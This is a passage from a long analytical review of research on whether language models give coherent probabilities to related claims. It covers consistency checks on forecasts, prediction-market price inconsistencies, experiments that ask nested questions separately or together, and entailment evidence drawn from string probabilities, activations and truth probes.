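Negation and paraphrase checks require an exact relation between two probabilities, so a large error in either direction is a failure. An entailment check fails only if the specific claim's probability is too far above the general claim's. At this threshold, a forecaster who picked every probability at random between 0 and 1 would fail 84% of the paraphrase checks but only 42% of the entailment checks.

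The lower failure rate on entailment therefore doesn't show that o1-mini handled entailment better than rewording. A fairer comparison is with half the paraphrase failure rate. If a model ignored which of two questions was broader, and its answers to them differed only as much as its answers to two wordings of one question, the narrower question would get the higher probability in about half of the cases where the two answers differ widely. Only those cases count as entailment violations.

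| Model and questions | Paraphrase failures | Half of that | Entailment failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, websites | 56% | 28% | 27% |
| o1-mini, news | 53% | 26.5% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini, news | 27% | 13.5% | 10% |
| GPT-4o, events up to 2028 | 37% | 18.5% | 7% |

On the website questions, o1-mini barely outperformed the hypothetical model that ignores breadth. Compared with the same hypothetical model, o1-mini did somewhat better on the news questions, and GPT-4o did much better on the questions about 2028. The comparison is rough because broadening a question changes more than its wording, so a model that ignored breadth might give answers further apart than the table assumes and fail more often.

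The table suggests that many of o1-mini's entailment failures came from unstable answers. More than half of the time, rewording a question moved the model's answer by roughly ten points. Shifts of that size will give the narrower claim the higher probability in many nested pairs, even if the model has no particular tendency to favor narrower claims. The plausibility hypothesis wouldn't predict many violations in pairs like the one about epidemics, since a stricter threshold doesn't make the claim more convincing. But answers this unstable are also hard to reconcile with one consistent picture of the world.

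The conjunction check is closer to the Linda problem, because it adds a second, related event. One item asks whether the United States will pass a law on the ethical use of AI in energy management and Canada will adopt a national AI policy, both before 2028. If the first event makes the second easier to imagine, a model might overrate the pair, as the forecasters in Istanbul overrated an invasion followed by a diplomatic break. o1-mini failed this check about as often as the entailment check. But a model can also fail by giving the pair too low a probability. If A has a probability of 90% and B has 80%, the pair must have at least 70%. The published rates combine both kinds of failure, so they don't show how often o1-mini committed the conjunction fallacy.

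The disjunction check also requires only inequalities, yet o1-mini failed it 48% of the time in both sets. One of these inequalities is the monotonicity rule again, since A entails "A or B". The two models in Li and colleagues' study gave "either/or" claims too little probability, and o1-mini may have had the same weakness. GPT-4o mini failed only 13% of the disjunction checks on news questions, so the weakness wasn't universal.

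### Do violations predict accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues compared each forecaster's average violation with its Brier score to find out whether violations indicate bad forecasts. A positive correlation means that forecasters with larger violations tended to be less accurate. These are the correlations for some of the checks, using the arbitrage metric.

| Check | Websites | News |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.51 | 0.21 |
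| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two-step conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Entailment violations predicted accuracy poorly, especially on the news questions. Violations of the conditional probability check predicted it much better, possibly because that check requires three probabilities to fit together exactly. A forecaster can pass an entailment check with two badly wrong probabilities as long as they are in the right order.

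These correlations all come from at most 14 forecasters, because the researchers tested 15 combinations of model and prompt and excluded any that did worse than answering 50% to everything. With 14 independent forecasters, a correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.82, and one of 0.21 with a true value from −0.36 to 0.67. But the forecasters weren't independent, since several were the same model with a different prompt. The correlation of 0.92 is stronger evidence, with a range from 0.76 to 0.97, but it is the highest of 40 correlations for individual checks, and the highest of that many is usually partly luck.

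The correlation could also arise because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, as the researchers acknowledge. They correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. The correlations were 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions, so an exam with no forecasting in it predicted accuracy slightly better than entailment violations did. A model trained on more recent data can also forecast better without reasoning any more consistently.

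Comparing a model with a later version of itself avoids some of these problems. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports the same checks for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B before and after further training in forecasting. On the arbitrage metric, the average violation fell from 0.010 to 0.003 for entailment and from 0.016 to 0.004 for conjunction, but rose from 0.043 to 0.063 for negation. If the training had given the model a more consistent picture of the world, negation should have improved too. The model may instead have learned something narrower, such as giving lower probabilities to more demanding questions.

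Correcting inconsistent forecasts can make them more accurate, but it doesn't always. Yuan and colleagues report that reconciling forecasts by examining the model's reasoning improved both consistency and accuracy, whereas Paleka and colleagues' correction method didn't reliably improve accuracy.

### Inconsistent prices in human markets

People also give inconsistent probabilities to related questions, even with money at stake. On the website Polymarket, they trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) examined the prices for 17,218 possible outcomes in markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025.

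A "yes" share and a "no" share in the same outcome should together cost $1, because exactly one of them will pay $1. For 7,051 of the outcomes, or 41%, the two prices at some point added up to noticeably less. Of 1,578 markets with several possible outcomes, 662 at some point had "yes" prices that didn't add up to $1. The paper gives its minimum gap as five cents in one place and two cents in another, but both are stricter than the roughly ten points that Paleka and colleagues allowed.

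The 41% may be too high because the researchers set a share's price to zero when nobody had traded it for about two and a half hours. If a "yes" share traded at 60 cents and the "no" share was idle, the two prices would seem to total 40 cents less than $1. This could explain why, whenever the researchers found that the two prices didn't add up to $1, the total was too low. The records of completed trades are firmer evidence. Traders made about $5.9 million by buying both shares for less than $1 in total, and about $4.7 million by selling both for more than $1.

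These errors resemble failures of the negation check. Entailment matters when two markets concern the same event. For example, one market asked which party would win Georgia in the 2024 presidential election, and another asked by what margin. A Democratic win by 3% to 4% entails a Democratic win, so it can't be more probable than a Democratic win. Saguillo and colleagues applied a stricter test, which required the prices of all the Democratic margins to add up to the price of a Democratic win.

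Such pairs were hard to find. A language model compared 46,360 pairs of election markets and labelled 1,576 of them as logically dependent. An automatic filter reduced these to 374, and the researchers kept 13 after a manual check. One of the 13 is still doubtful, because it links the winner in New York to whether the state would "move right". The paper's justification is New York's history of voting Democratic, which does not make the two outcomes logically dependent.

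The researchers describe the price gaps for 11 of the pairs. One pair had no gaps, and the rest had a median of eight. Most gaps appeared when there was little trading, and the maximum possible profit from a gap averaged about $100. Traders made almost $40 million from all the inconsistencies in the study, but the amounts listed for pairs of related markets total only about $95,000.

These figures don't show whether people or models are more consistent. The 41% includes any outcome whose prices were inconsistent at even one moment, whereas o1-mini's 27% comes from a single round of questions. Market prices also combine the views of many traders, so they can be inconsistent even if each trader is coherent. Imannezhad and colleagues' comparison of individual people with GPT-5 is fairer, and there the people made about three times as many conjunction errors. But markets can correct inconsistencies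 in a way that a model answering each question separately can't, because a trader who notices two conflicting prices can profit from trades that make them more consistent.

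## Asking related claims separately or together

A model that gets each question in a new conversation can't compare its answers. Several researchers have therefore put related questions into one conversation or one prompt and checked whether the model still gives a specific claim a higher probability than the general claim it entails.

### Thirty scenarios asked in two ways

Filbry and colleagues made this comparison with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model that doesn't reason before replying. They prepared ten scenarios for each of three rules. Ten are nested chains of six thresholds, such as Nvidia's share price closing below $150, $140, $130, $120, $110 or $100 on some day in 2026. Ten pair an event with its negation, and ten pair two wordings of the same question.

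The models answered every question once in a separate conversation and once in a conversation with the related questions. In the shared conversation, the questions came one after another, and earlier answers stayed in the model's context. The models were instructed to answer with a single number between 0 and 1.

When asked about related claims in separate conversations, the models broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. In shared conversations, Gemini's violation rate fell to 10%, and Gemma broke a rule in only one of the 30 scenarios. Qwen's violation rates also fell markedly.

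The table shows some of the reversals from separate conversations.

| Model | Broader claim | Narrower claim |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026: 60% | At least 75% of Donbass: 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nvidia closes below $150 on some day in 2026: 80% | Below $140: 90% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass: 70% | At least 75% of Donbass: 80% |
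| Qwen 2.5 32B | Nvidia closes below $140: 30% | Below $130: 60% |

Filbry and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate violations, so the answers are not typical. But the reversals are large, and the plausibility hypothesis doesn't readily explain them, because a stricter threshold adds no convincing detail.

### How easily a scenario could fail

The underlying events come from ForecastBench, a public collection of forecasting questions. Filbry and colleagues wrote the variants themselves and don't explain how they selected the events. Some subjects appear twice, so the 30 scenarios are not fully independent. Nvidia's share price, for example, appears in both a chain and a pair of rewordings.

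The scoring is strict because a chain of six claims fails if any of its 15 pairs is out of order by any amount. Random variation alone could therefore produce a high failure rate. Suppose a model's average answers fall by five points at each step, and each single answer has a random error with a standard deviation of five points. Each of the five adjacent pairs then has a 76% chance of being in the right order. If these pairs were independent, all five would be in order in 25% of chains (0.76⁵). The true figure is lower, because an error that widens the gap on one side of a claim narrows the gap on the other. At least three quarters of the chains would therefore fail, even though the average answers are in the right order. With a standard deviation of two points, about 18% would fail.

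It is hard to tell how many of the failed chains reflect a stable error without knowing how much each model's answers vary between runs. Reversals of 20 or 30 points are less likely to be due to chance than reversals of one or two, but both count the same in the scoring.

Some of the other pairs are also imperfect. In one, the first claim is that Elon Musk will be removed as head of Tesla before 2027, and the second is that he will still hold the post on January 1, 2027. If he resigned, both claims would be false, so a coherent forecaster could give them a total below 100%. In another pair, courts "blocking" restrictions on postal ballots is supposed to be equivalent to "striking down" the restrictions, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. The ten nested chains don't have this problem, since meeting each threshold clearly entails meeting the easier ones.

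The sample is too small to estimate low failure rates precisely. One failure in 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. Only ten chains test the monotonicity rule, and a model that kept all ten in order could still fail on as many as 26% of similar chains. The drop between the two conditions is firmer evidence than either rate because both conditions used the same scenarios and scoring.

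### Fourteen claims about a share

Andrews and Sarkar used numerical ranges, which leave no doubt about wording. They showed models a share's daily returns over the previous 60 trading days and asked about the next day's return, measured in standard deviations. The return could fall into one of four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or 1 and above. Each range is one claim, and so is each combination of two or three ranges, which makes 14 claims. In 36 pairs of these claims, one entails the other.

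The test used 50 dates between August and December 2025, with two shares for each date. The standard prompt left out the company's name, and the researchers asked each question in a separate session. They collected 365,100 answers from 15 models, but 345,500 came from GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's downloadable model. The other 14 models answered only the basic questions, once each.

GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.0021 per unit staked. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at 0.199. GPT-OSS-120B's answers needed to change by no more than about 0.2 percentage points on average to become coherent, while at least one of Mistral's had to change by about 20 points.

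The models differed far less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. Some of the models may have seen the outcomes in their training data, which would distort their accuracy scores but not the measurement of their coherence.

### Reversed order or wrong totals

The guaranteed profit reflects violations of any rule of probability, so a high profit doesn't show that a model broke the monotonicity rule, but it does limit how badly the model could have broken it. If moving each answer by at most 0.2 points makes a set coherent, no narrower claim can be more than 0.4 points above a broader one. GPT-OSS-120B's largest reversal was therefore at most about 0.4 points on average, and often there may have been none.

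Mistral's profit is consistent with reversals of up to 40 points, but it could also arise without any. Suppose a model gives 5% to each of the four ranges. A bookmaker can buy a quarter-unit bet on each range for a total of 0.05 and is certain to receive 0.25, for a profit of 0.20. The model could still give every broader claim a higher probability than the narrower ones it contains. Its mistake would be that its probabilities for the four ranges add up to 20% instead of 100%.

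Andrews and Sarkar's main illustration is also a failure of addition, since 40.00% and 38.33% should have added up to 81.67%. To two decimal places, the three numbers are 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. The model was given 60 past returns, so it probably counted how many fell into each range and miscounted at least once. If so, the incoherence reflects the model's counting more than its view of the share.

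Two more experiments help separate addition from entailment. In the first, the researchers showed the model the histories of two shares from the same date and added claims about both, such as "A falls below −1 and B falls below −1". Adding these claims raised the profit by 0.0024. Because adding claims can never lower the profit, the researchers then compared sets with the same number of claims.

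Each of these sets contained eight claims. Four gave the possible ranges for share A, and the other four each combined a range for A with a range for the other share. In "linked" sets, the four combined claims paired the same range for A with each possible range for the other share, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability that A fell in that range. In "dispersed" sets, each combined claim used a different range for A, so this constraint did not apply.

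Every set had four pairs in which a combined claim entailed a simpler one, and across all the sets, the linked and dispersed versions contained the same 32 pairs, grouped differently. But linked sets had a profit 0.00097 higher on average, so the extra incoherence must come mainly from the additional total, not from more reversals. When the combined claims were about one share on two different days, the difference was 0.0021, as large as the model's profit on the basic questions.

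### Fourteen questions in one prompt

Andrews and Sarkar then varied how they asked GPT-OSS-120B about the 14 basic claims.

| Change | Effect on guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| A claim and its negation in one prompt | Lower |
| Two claims in one prompt, neither entailing the other | Higher |
| All 14 claims in one prompt | Almost zero |
| How often past returns fell into each range | Lower |
| Instructions to count past returns, then use judgement | Much higher |
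| The company's name | Somewhat higher |
| The company's name and a news headline | Much higher |

With all 14 claims in one prompt, the remaining profit was about what rounding would produce. The claims came in random order, so the model could not succeed just by lowering its answer at each step. But it could estimate the four basic ranges first and add them to answer the rest. When the model gets each question separately, it has to redo the estimates each time and may get different results.

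Asking about a claim together with its negation made the answers more coherent, but pairing it with a more loosely connected claim made them less coherent. One explanation is that the first probability influenced the second even when, by the rules of probability, it should have had little effect.

Supplying the past frequencies probably helped because the model no longer had to count. Instructions to count and then use judgement had the opposite effect, perhaps because the model adjusted each count separately and by a different amount. A headline may be useful information, but it could cause the same problem, because a model that reinterprets it for every question can easily give it more weight in one answer than in another.

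Questions about the distant future also produced less coherent answers. For a single trading day two, five or ten years ahead, the average profit was between 0.0070 and 0.0080, more than three times the average for the next day. The model had the same 60 past returns, but the prompt was longer and included an instruction to assume that the company's shares would still be trading.

### Repeated answers and irrelevant remarks

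GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence is mostly systematic, since it gave the same answer on all five runs to 95% of questions. Noise may still contribute, because if the other 5% were spread evenly, about half of all sets of 14 questions would contain at least one of them. Averaging the five answers before scoring tests the effect of noise more directly, and it reduced the profit only modestly. Repeating a question to this model will usually produce the same number, so it won't reveal the conflict with the model's other answers.

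Irrelevant remarks can also make the answers less coherent. The researchers added one of seven remarks from the person asking, and six of them significantly raised the profit. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" had an effect, as did a remark that the person's phone battery was at 70%. The profit rose most when the person said they felt really optimistic, or said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. In the worst case, an irrelevant remark multiplied the profit by about ten.

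This doesn't mean that the remarks caused many reversals. Suppose the gut feeling pulls every answer one twentieth of the way towards 70%:

new answer = 0.95 × old answer + 0.05 × 70%

All the answers change by the same formula, so they stay in the same order and no nested pair violates the monotonicity rule. But the probabilities of the four ranges, which used to add up to 100%, now add up to 95% + 4 × 3.5% = 109%. A bookmaker who sells a quarter-unit bet on each range collects 0.2725 and pays out 0.25, for a guaranteed profit of 0.0225, about ten times the usual profit for GPT-OSS-120B.

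A user's remarks would have to affect the two answers differently to make a specific claim seem more probable than the general claim it entails. That could easily happen when people ask related questions on different occasions. One person might mention feeling optimistic when asking about a broad claim, and another might mention being worried when asking about a narrower one. Andrews and Sarkar used the same remark for all the claims in a set, so their experiment doesn't measure how often different remarks cause such reversals.

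### Whole events in one reply

Most models do very well on nested claims when they forecast all of them in one reply. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Prophet Arena, a benchmark built from questions on the prediction market Kalshi. A single question can have many possible outcomes. For example, a question about bitcoin's price at the end of 2026 might include "above $200,000" and "above $220,000".

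The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to find nested chains among the outcomes. They then calculated the share of adjacent links in the right order, counting ties as correct, and averaged this over chains and events.

| Model | Links in the right order |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.9% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning effort | 99.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 96.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.5% |
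| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.7% |
| GPT-4o | 93.0% |
| o3-mini | 93.0% |
| Grok-3 Mini | 90.1% |

Of the 21 models and settings tested, 16 scored above 97%. GPT-5 did better with more reasoning, but two other reasoning models, o3-mini and Grok-3 Mini, did not do well.

These scores are more lenient than Filbry and colleagues' failure rates because one reversed link doesn't make the whole chain count as a failure. If each link independently had a 97% chance of being correct, 14% of six-claim chains would contain a reversal. That share would be 41% at Grok-3 Mini's score and about 2.5% at the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both groups tested.

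The prompt makes the task easier in two ways. It lists all of an event's outcomes and asks for a short rationale followed by a probability for each one, so the model can compare them before it answers. It also includes the latest market price of every outcome. A model could score well by staying close to those prices, which will usually be in the right order. Yang and colleagues tell the models not to rely on market data alone, but the prices could still influence the order of the models' probabilities.

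When exactly one outcome of an event could happen, the models' probabilities for the outcomes also added up to about 100% in at least 99.3% of cases. All 21 scores were within 0.3 percentage points of each other. The models differ widely, so such similar scores suggest that the few failures came from the same events, perhaps because Gemini 2.5 Flash had wrongly labelled their outcomes as exclusive.

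Yang and colleagues take the results as a sign of mature logical reasoning. But they did not ask about the same outcomes separately, so we can't tell from the scores how much seeing the claims and prices together helped the models.

### Applying the rule or adjusting an earlier number

There are two ways to explain why models do better when they see related claims together. A model may recognize that one claim entails another and apply the rule that the first can't be more probable than the second. Or it may start from a number it has already given and adjust it a little.

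Filbry and colleagues' chains don't distinguish between these explanations, because the shared conversations always ran from the broadest claim to the narrowest. A model that understands the rule will give falling or level probabilities, but so will one that subtracts a few points from its last answer whenever the threshold gets stricter. Since ties pass, a model could even pass by repeating its first answer six times.

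Simple copying can't explain all the models' results. A model that gives 35% to a Chinese blockade of Taiwan and repeats that number for "no blockade" is inconsistent, because the two probabilities total 70% instead of 100%. Because the models improved on negations, they must at least have changed the number in a suitable way.

However, Gemma's near-perfect result is slightly suspicious. It failed only one scenario in the shared conversations, so it must have passed at least one of the two pairs, about Musk and the postal ballots, whose claims were not exact opposites or equivalents. Passing required the two probabilities to add up to exactly 100% or to match exactly, but a careful forecaster might have allowed for a resignation or a temporary court order. Gemma may have treated those possibilities as negligible, or it may have derived its second number from the first without accounting for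 them.

GPT-OSS-120B's answers to all 14 questions at once are better evidence that a model can apply the rules, because the claims came in random order and small adjustments from one number to the next would rarely produce so many correct totals. But the less coherent answers to loosely related pairs suggest that a nearby number or question can influence the same model's answers.

Other experiments confirm that models tend to stick to an answer shown in their prompt. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then asked it again, often adding advice that supposedly came from a second model. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the prompt hid its first choice and 13.1% of the time when the prompt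 showed it. When the prompt showed its first choice and included no advice, Gemma never changed its answer.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar effect in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text. After the model had reasoned and answered once, it became almost certain to repeat the answer in later rounds, without becoming more accurate.

To check whether Gemma was just copying, Kumaran and colleagues gave it an easy task, choosing the even number from a pair. They replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one and asked again. Gemma changed the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answer, so it was clearly still using the question. But it is much easier to tell that 37 isn't even than that 60% is a poor forecast, so a model might keep a planted probability more often.

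If a model gets its later answers by adjusting its first number, a poor first answer will make the rest of the chain less accurate while making it look consistent. Revising forecasts can also make them more consistent but less accurate. Yuan and colleagues found that a language model without special training removed every violation from GPT-5.1's related forecasts but made their Brier score about 4% worse.

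### An experiment with planted answers

Researchers could separate the two explanations by planting a false earlier answer that the monotonicity rule allows. Suppose that, in separate conversations, a model gives 60% to Russia controlling at least 70% of Donbass and 55% to Russia controlling at least 75%. The researchers would then start a new conversation in which the model appears to have given one of these claims a very different probability, and ask about the other.

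| Planted answer | Next question | If the model applies the rule | If it adjusts the earlier number |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 70% of Donbass: 95% | At least 75% of Donbass | About 55% | Slightly below 95% |
| At least 75% of Donbass: 5% | At least 70% of Donbass | About 60% | Slightly above 5% |
| At least 70% of Donbass: 30% | At least 75% of Donbass | At most 30% | Slightly below 30% |

In the first two rows, the model could give its usual answer without coming close to breaking the rule. If its answer still moves most of the way towards the planted number, it is adjusting that number. Both explanations predict a low answer in the third row, so an experiment that planted only low probabilities for broad claims couldn't distinguish between them.

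A model that appears to have answered 95% a moment ago could, however, reasonably treat that answer as evidence, since it may have had a good reason for giving it. The researchers could allow for this by telling the model that a random number generator had produced the earlier figure. If the model's answer still moved towards 95%, the model would be reacting to the number itself. They could also attach the same 95% to an unrelated claim, such as one about baseball attendance, to measure how far any visible number shifts the answer.

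Changing the order of the questions would be an easier test. Filbry and colleagues could rerun their ten chains from the narrowest claim to the broadest, and again in random order. A model that applies the rule should do equally well in every order, while one that has only learned to lower its answer at each step would do badly when a broader claim comes next.

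## Sentence probabilities and internal activations

Every study described so far obtained credences by asking a model questions. Researchers can instead calculate the probability a model gives to a claim's words, or examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads the claim.

### The probability of a string of words

Multiplying a model's next-token probabilities gives a probability for any string of tokens:

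P(string) = P(first token) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two) × …

The result estimates how often a text begins with these words, which is different from how likely the claim is to be true. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) uses separate symbols for the two quantities. The string's probability also differs from the probability of the token "yes" after a question about the claim.

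No factor can exceed 1, so adding words never raises the product. A string is at least as probable as any longer string that begins with it, whatever the words mean. Here are some made-up numbers for the election example.

| String | Factors for the words after "She wins" | Probability per million |
|---|---|---|
| She wins | – | 100 |
| She wins by at least 1% | 0.01 × 0.05 | 0.05 |
| She wins by at least 5% | 0.01 × 0.20 | 0.20 |
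| She wins or loses | 0.001 | 0.10 |

"She wins" is more probable than "She wins by at least 5%", as the monotonicity rule requires. But the same arithmetic makes "She wins" a thousand times more probable than "She wins or loses", which it entails and which is almost certainly true. When a chain changes a word instead of adding one, either string can be more probable. In the table, the 5% string is four times as probable as the 1% string because this imaginary model predicts that writers will mention 5% more often.

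Correcting for length doesn't help. If each word is one token, the average probability per token (the geometric mean) is 0.010 for "She wins" and 0.018 for "She wins or loses", so the longer string now scores higher. Including the full stop also removes the guarantee that the shorter string is at least as probable, because "She wins." may be rarer than some longer sentence if writers seldom stop there. The order of a chain of string probabilities is therefore not evidence for or against coherence.

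String probabilities still matter for the plausibility hypothesis, because they are a rough measure of how natural a sentence sounds.

### Recovering entailment from an ideal model

Even if a string's probability is not a credence, one could infer which claims entail which from the probabilities of many strings. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen proved that this is possible with a perfect model, given certain assumptions about the people who wrote its training text.

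In their simplest case, a speaker picks at random from the sentences he believes. Suppose John has no cats, one cat or two cats, each with probability 1/3, and there are only three sentences: "John has no cats", "John has at least one cat" and "John has at least two cats". The speaker knows how many cats John has and says two sentences in a row, possibly the same one twice.

| Said first | Said second | Probability |
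|---|---|---|
| At least two | At least one | 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 |
| At least two | At least two | 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 |
| At least one | At least two | 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 |
| At least one | At least one | 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 5/12 |

After "at least two", the speaker is just as likely to say "at least one" as to repeat himself, because both sentences are true whenever he could have said "at least two". After "at least one", he is more likely to repeat himself than to say "at least two", because John might have only one cat. In general, x entails y exactly when P(x, then y) = P(x, then x). Someone who knew only how often people say things could use this equation to work out which situations make each sentence true, or at least whether one sentence is true in every situation where another is.

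People don't choose true sentences at random, so the main theorem assumes speakers who weigh the information a sentence gives a listener against the effort of saying it. The researchers call them Gricean, after the philosopher Paul Grice. For such speakers, x entails y exactly when:

P(x, then y) / P(x, then stop) = P(y, then y) / P(y, then stop)

Each ratio compares saying y with saying nothing more. If x entails y, a listener who has heard x learns nothing new from y, just as they learn nothing new from hearing y a second time. The ratios then depend only on the effort of saying y, so they are equal. The proof assumes that listeners absorb everything they hear, so repetition never helps them. According to an erratum, the test can wrongly indicate entailment for rare pairs of sentences that almost contradict each other.

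The test is impractical for longer sentences because each one is so rare. Merrill and his co-authors estimate that testing four-word sentences by counting them in a corpus would take about 10^10 sentences of text, roughly the amount used to train GPT-3, while ten-word sentences would take about 10^17. A language model can estimate the probability of a sentence it has never seen, but the formula uses the probability of saying y twice in a row. People rarely do that, so a model can predict ordinary text very well and still estimate this probability badly. Simple models did partly recover the entailments in a toy language with three possible situations and seven utterances.

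Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. On four large collections of sentence pairs, the test distinguished entailment from non-entailment better than chance, but in the wrong direction. Entailed sentences were more likely to follow than the theory predicted.

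The assumption about repetition seems to be at fault. In six collections of text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the five before them. If speakers avoided redundancy, the rate should be well under 0.01%. People repeat points for emphasis, and they draw conclusions. For example, one restaurant reviewer describes watery oysters at length and then writes that they were disappointing.

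The original direction worked for sentences built with "and" or "or", and mostly for sentences about numbers. Most nested chains use these constructions, so there may be no test that works in one direction for all sentences.

Merrill and colleagues' results weaken the case for the plausibility hypothesis, because they show that the text people write contains information about entailment and that real models learn some of it. But a model could have this information and not use it when asked for a probability.

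### Possible, improbable and impossible events

String probabilities also depend on whether the event is typical and whether the words belong together. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, separated these influences with sentences that differ in one word. One set begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and ends with one of five words:

- "doctor" is possible and typical.
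- "patient" is possible but unusual, and related to the topic.
- "guest" is possible but unusual, and unrelated to the topic.
- "medication" is impossible but related to the topic.
- "stamp" is impossible and unrelated to the topic.

The impossible sentences all give an inanimate thing a role that only a living being can have. The researchers tested whether base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chatbots, gave the possible sentence in each pair the higher probability. Each comparison used 154 pairs of English sentences. The table shows the percentage of pairs that three of the models got right, and uses the words about the cure to represent each type of sentence.

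| Possible and impossible word | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor / medication | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| patient / stamp | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| patient / medication | 79% | 73% | 79% |
| guest / stamp | 79% | 75% | 77% |
| guest / medication | 31% | 17% | 39% |

In the hardest comparison, every model scored between 17% and 43%, below the 50% expected from guessing. No model scored above 50% on the equivalent Mandarin sentences either. In a family of ten models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, performance on this comparison never rose above chance during training, even for the largest.

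These probabilities aren't credences. If they were, they would break the monotonicity rule, because an impossible claim is true in no possible situation, so it entails every other claim and can't be more probable than any of them. A model that gives "medication" a higher probability than "guest" may still be correctly predicting what people write. Word frequency also had a strong effect. In a statistical analysis of all the English comparisons, common words raised a sentence's probability even after accounting for typicality and relatedness, though how common a word is has little to do with how believable an event is.

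The results show that models contain a readily available measure of plausibility of the kind the hypothesis needs, and that this measure can rank impossible events above possible ones. To connect it to credences, researchers would have to ask chatbots how likely the same events are and see whether the answers contain the same mistakes. A chatbot would probably not rate a medication as more likely than a guest to have discovered a cure.

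### Event plausibility in the activations

Chatbots might not repeat these mistakes, because models have better information than their string probabilities suggest. A model processes text in layers, each of which represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for signs in these activations of four kinds of event: probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and inconceivable (with yesterday).

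They took pairs of sentences of different kinds, such as one impossible and one probable. For each pair, they subtracted the first sentence's activations at the final full stop from the second's, then averaged the differences across pairs. In this example, the average is a direction in activation space from impossible to probable. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's activations lay further along that direction.

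In models with at least two billion parameters, this method matched or beat string probability for every pair of categories in three other datasets. One of these datasets included misleading pairs like the guest and the medication, such as research funded by a traveller or by a microscope. Using string probability consistently gave the wrong answer for these pairs, while using the activations usually gave the right one. Results for smaller models were mixed. The directions may also affect what a model writes. When the researchers added them to two models' activations, the models' sentences became stranger in roughly the intended way, but the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

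One of their examples happens to be a nested chain, because someone who stays awake for five years also stays awake for five days and for five hours. The researchers fitted a statistical model that used either Gemma 2 9B's activations or its string probabilities to predict what share of people would call each event possible.

| Someone is about to stay awake for | From activations | From string probability | People who said "possible" |
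|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 94% | 59% | 100% |
| 5 days | 67% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 years | 25% | 60% | 5% |

The predictions from activations fall at each step, while those from string probability hardly change and are slightly out of order. But this is a single chain, which the researchers chose as an illustration. The percentages also come from a model fitted to human judgments about other events, so some of the correct order may come from those judgments.

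These findings count against a crude version of the plausibility hypothesis, in which a model can only tell which words usually go together. They are compatible with a subtler version, in which a model judges how likely an event is by how typical it seems. The direction from improbable to probable correlated strongly with people's ratings of how likely events are, but people can commit the conjunction fallacy when they make such ratings. A model could therefore represent typicality very accurately and still rate "feminist bank teller" as more likely than "bank teller". None of the tests compared a general claim with a more specific one whose added detail made it seem more likely.

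### Truth probes

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They give the model statements they have labelled true or false, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", and record the activations. A linear probe then learns a weight for each number:

score = weight₁ × activation₁ + weight₂ × activation₂ + … + constant

A high score means "true". The probe usually converts it to a number between 0 and 1, which looks like a credence.

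If the score reflects what a statement means, it should still separate true statements from false ones after logical changes to the sentence. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, including animals, cities and inventors, and tested them on the negations. They measured success with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

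| Model | Topics with an AUROC above 0.5 on negations |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 6 of 6 |

On Llama 2 7B, the probes apparently learned something that correlates with truth only in affirmative sentences. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that earlier researchers were wrong to blame the probes for failures on negation. The trend is clear, but the standard for success is low, since an AUROC of 0.51 meets it.

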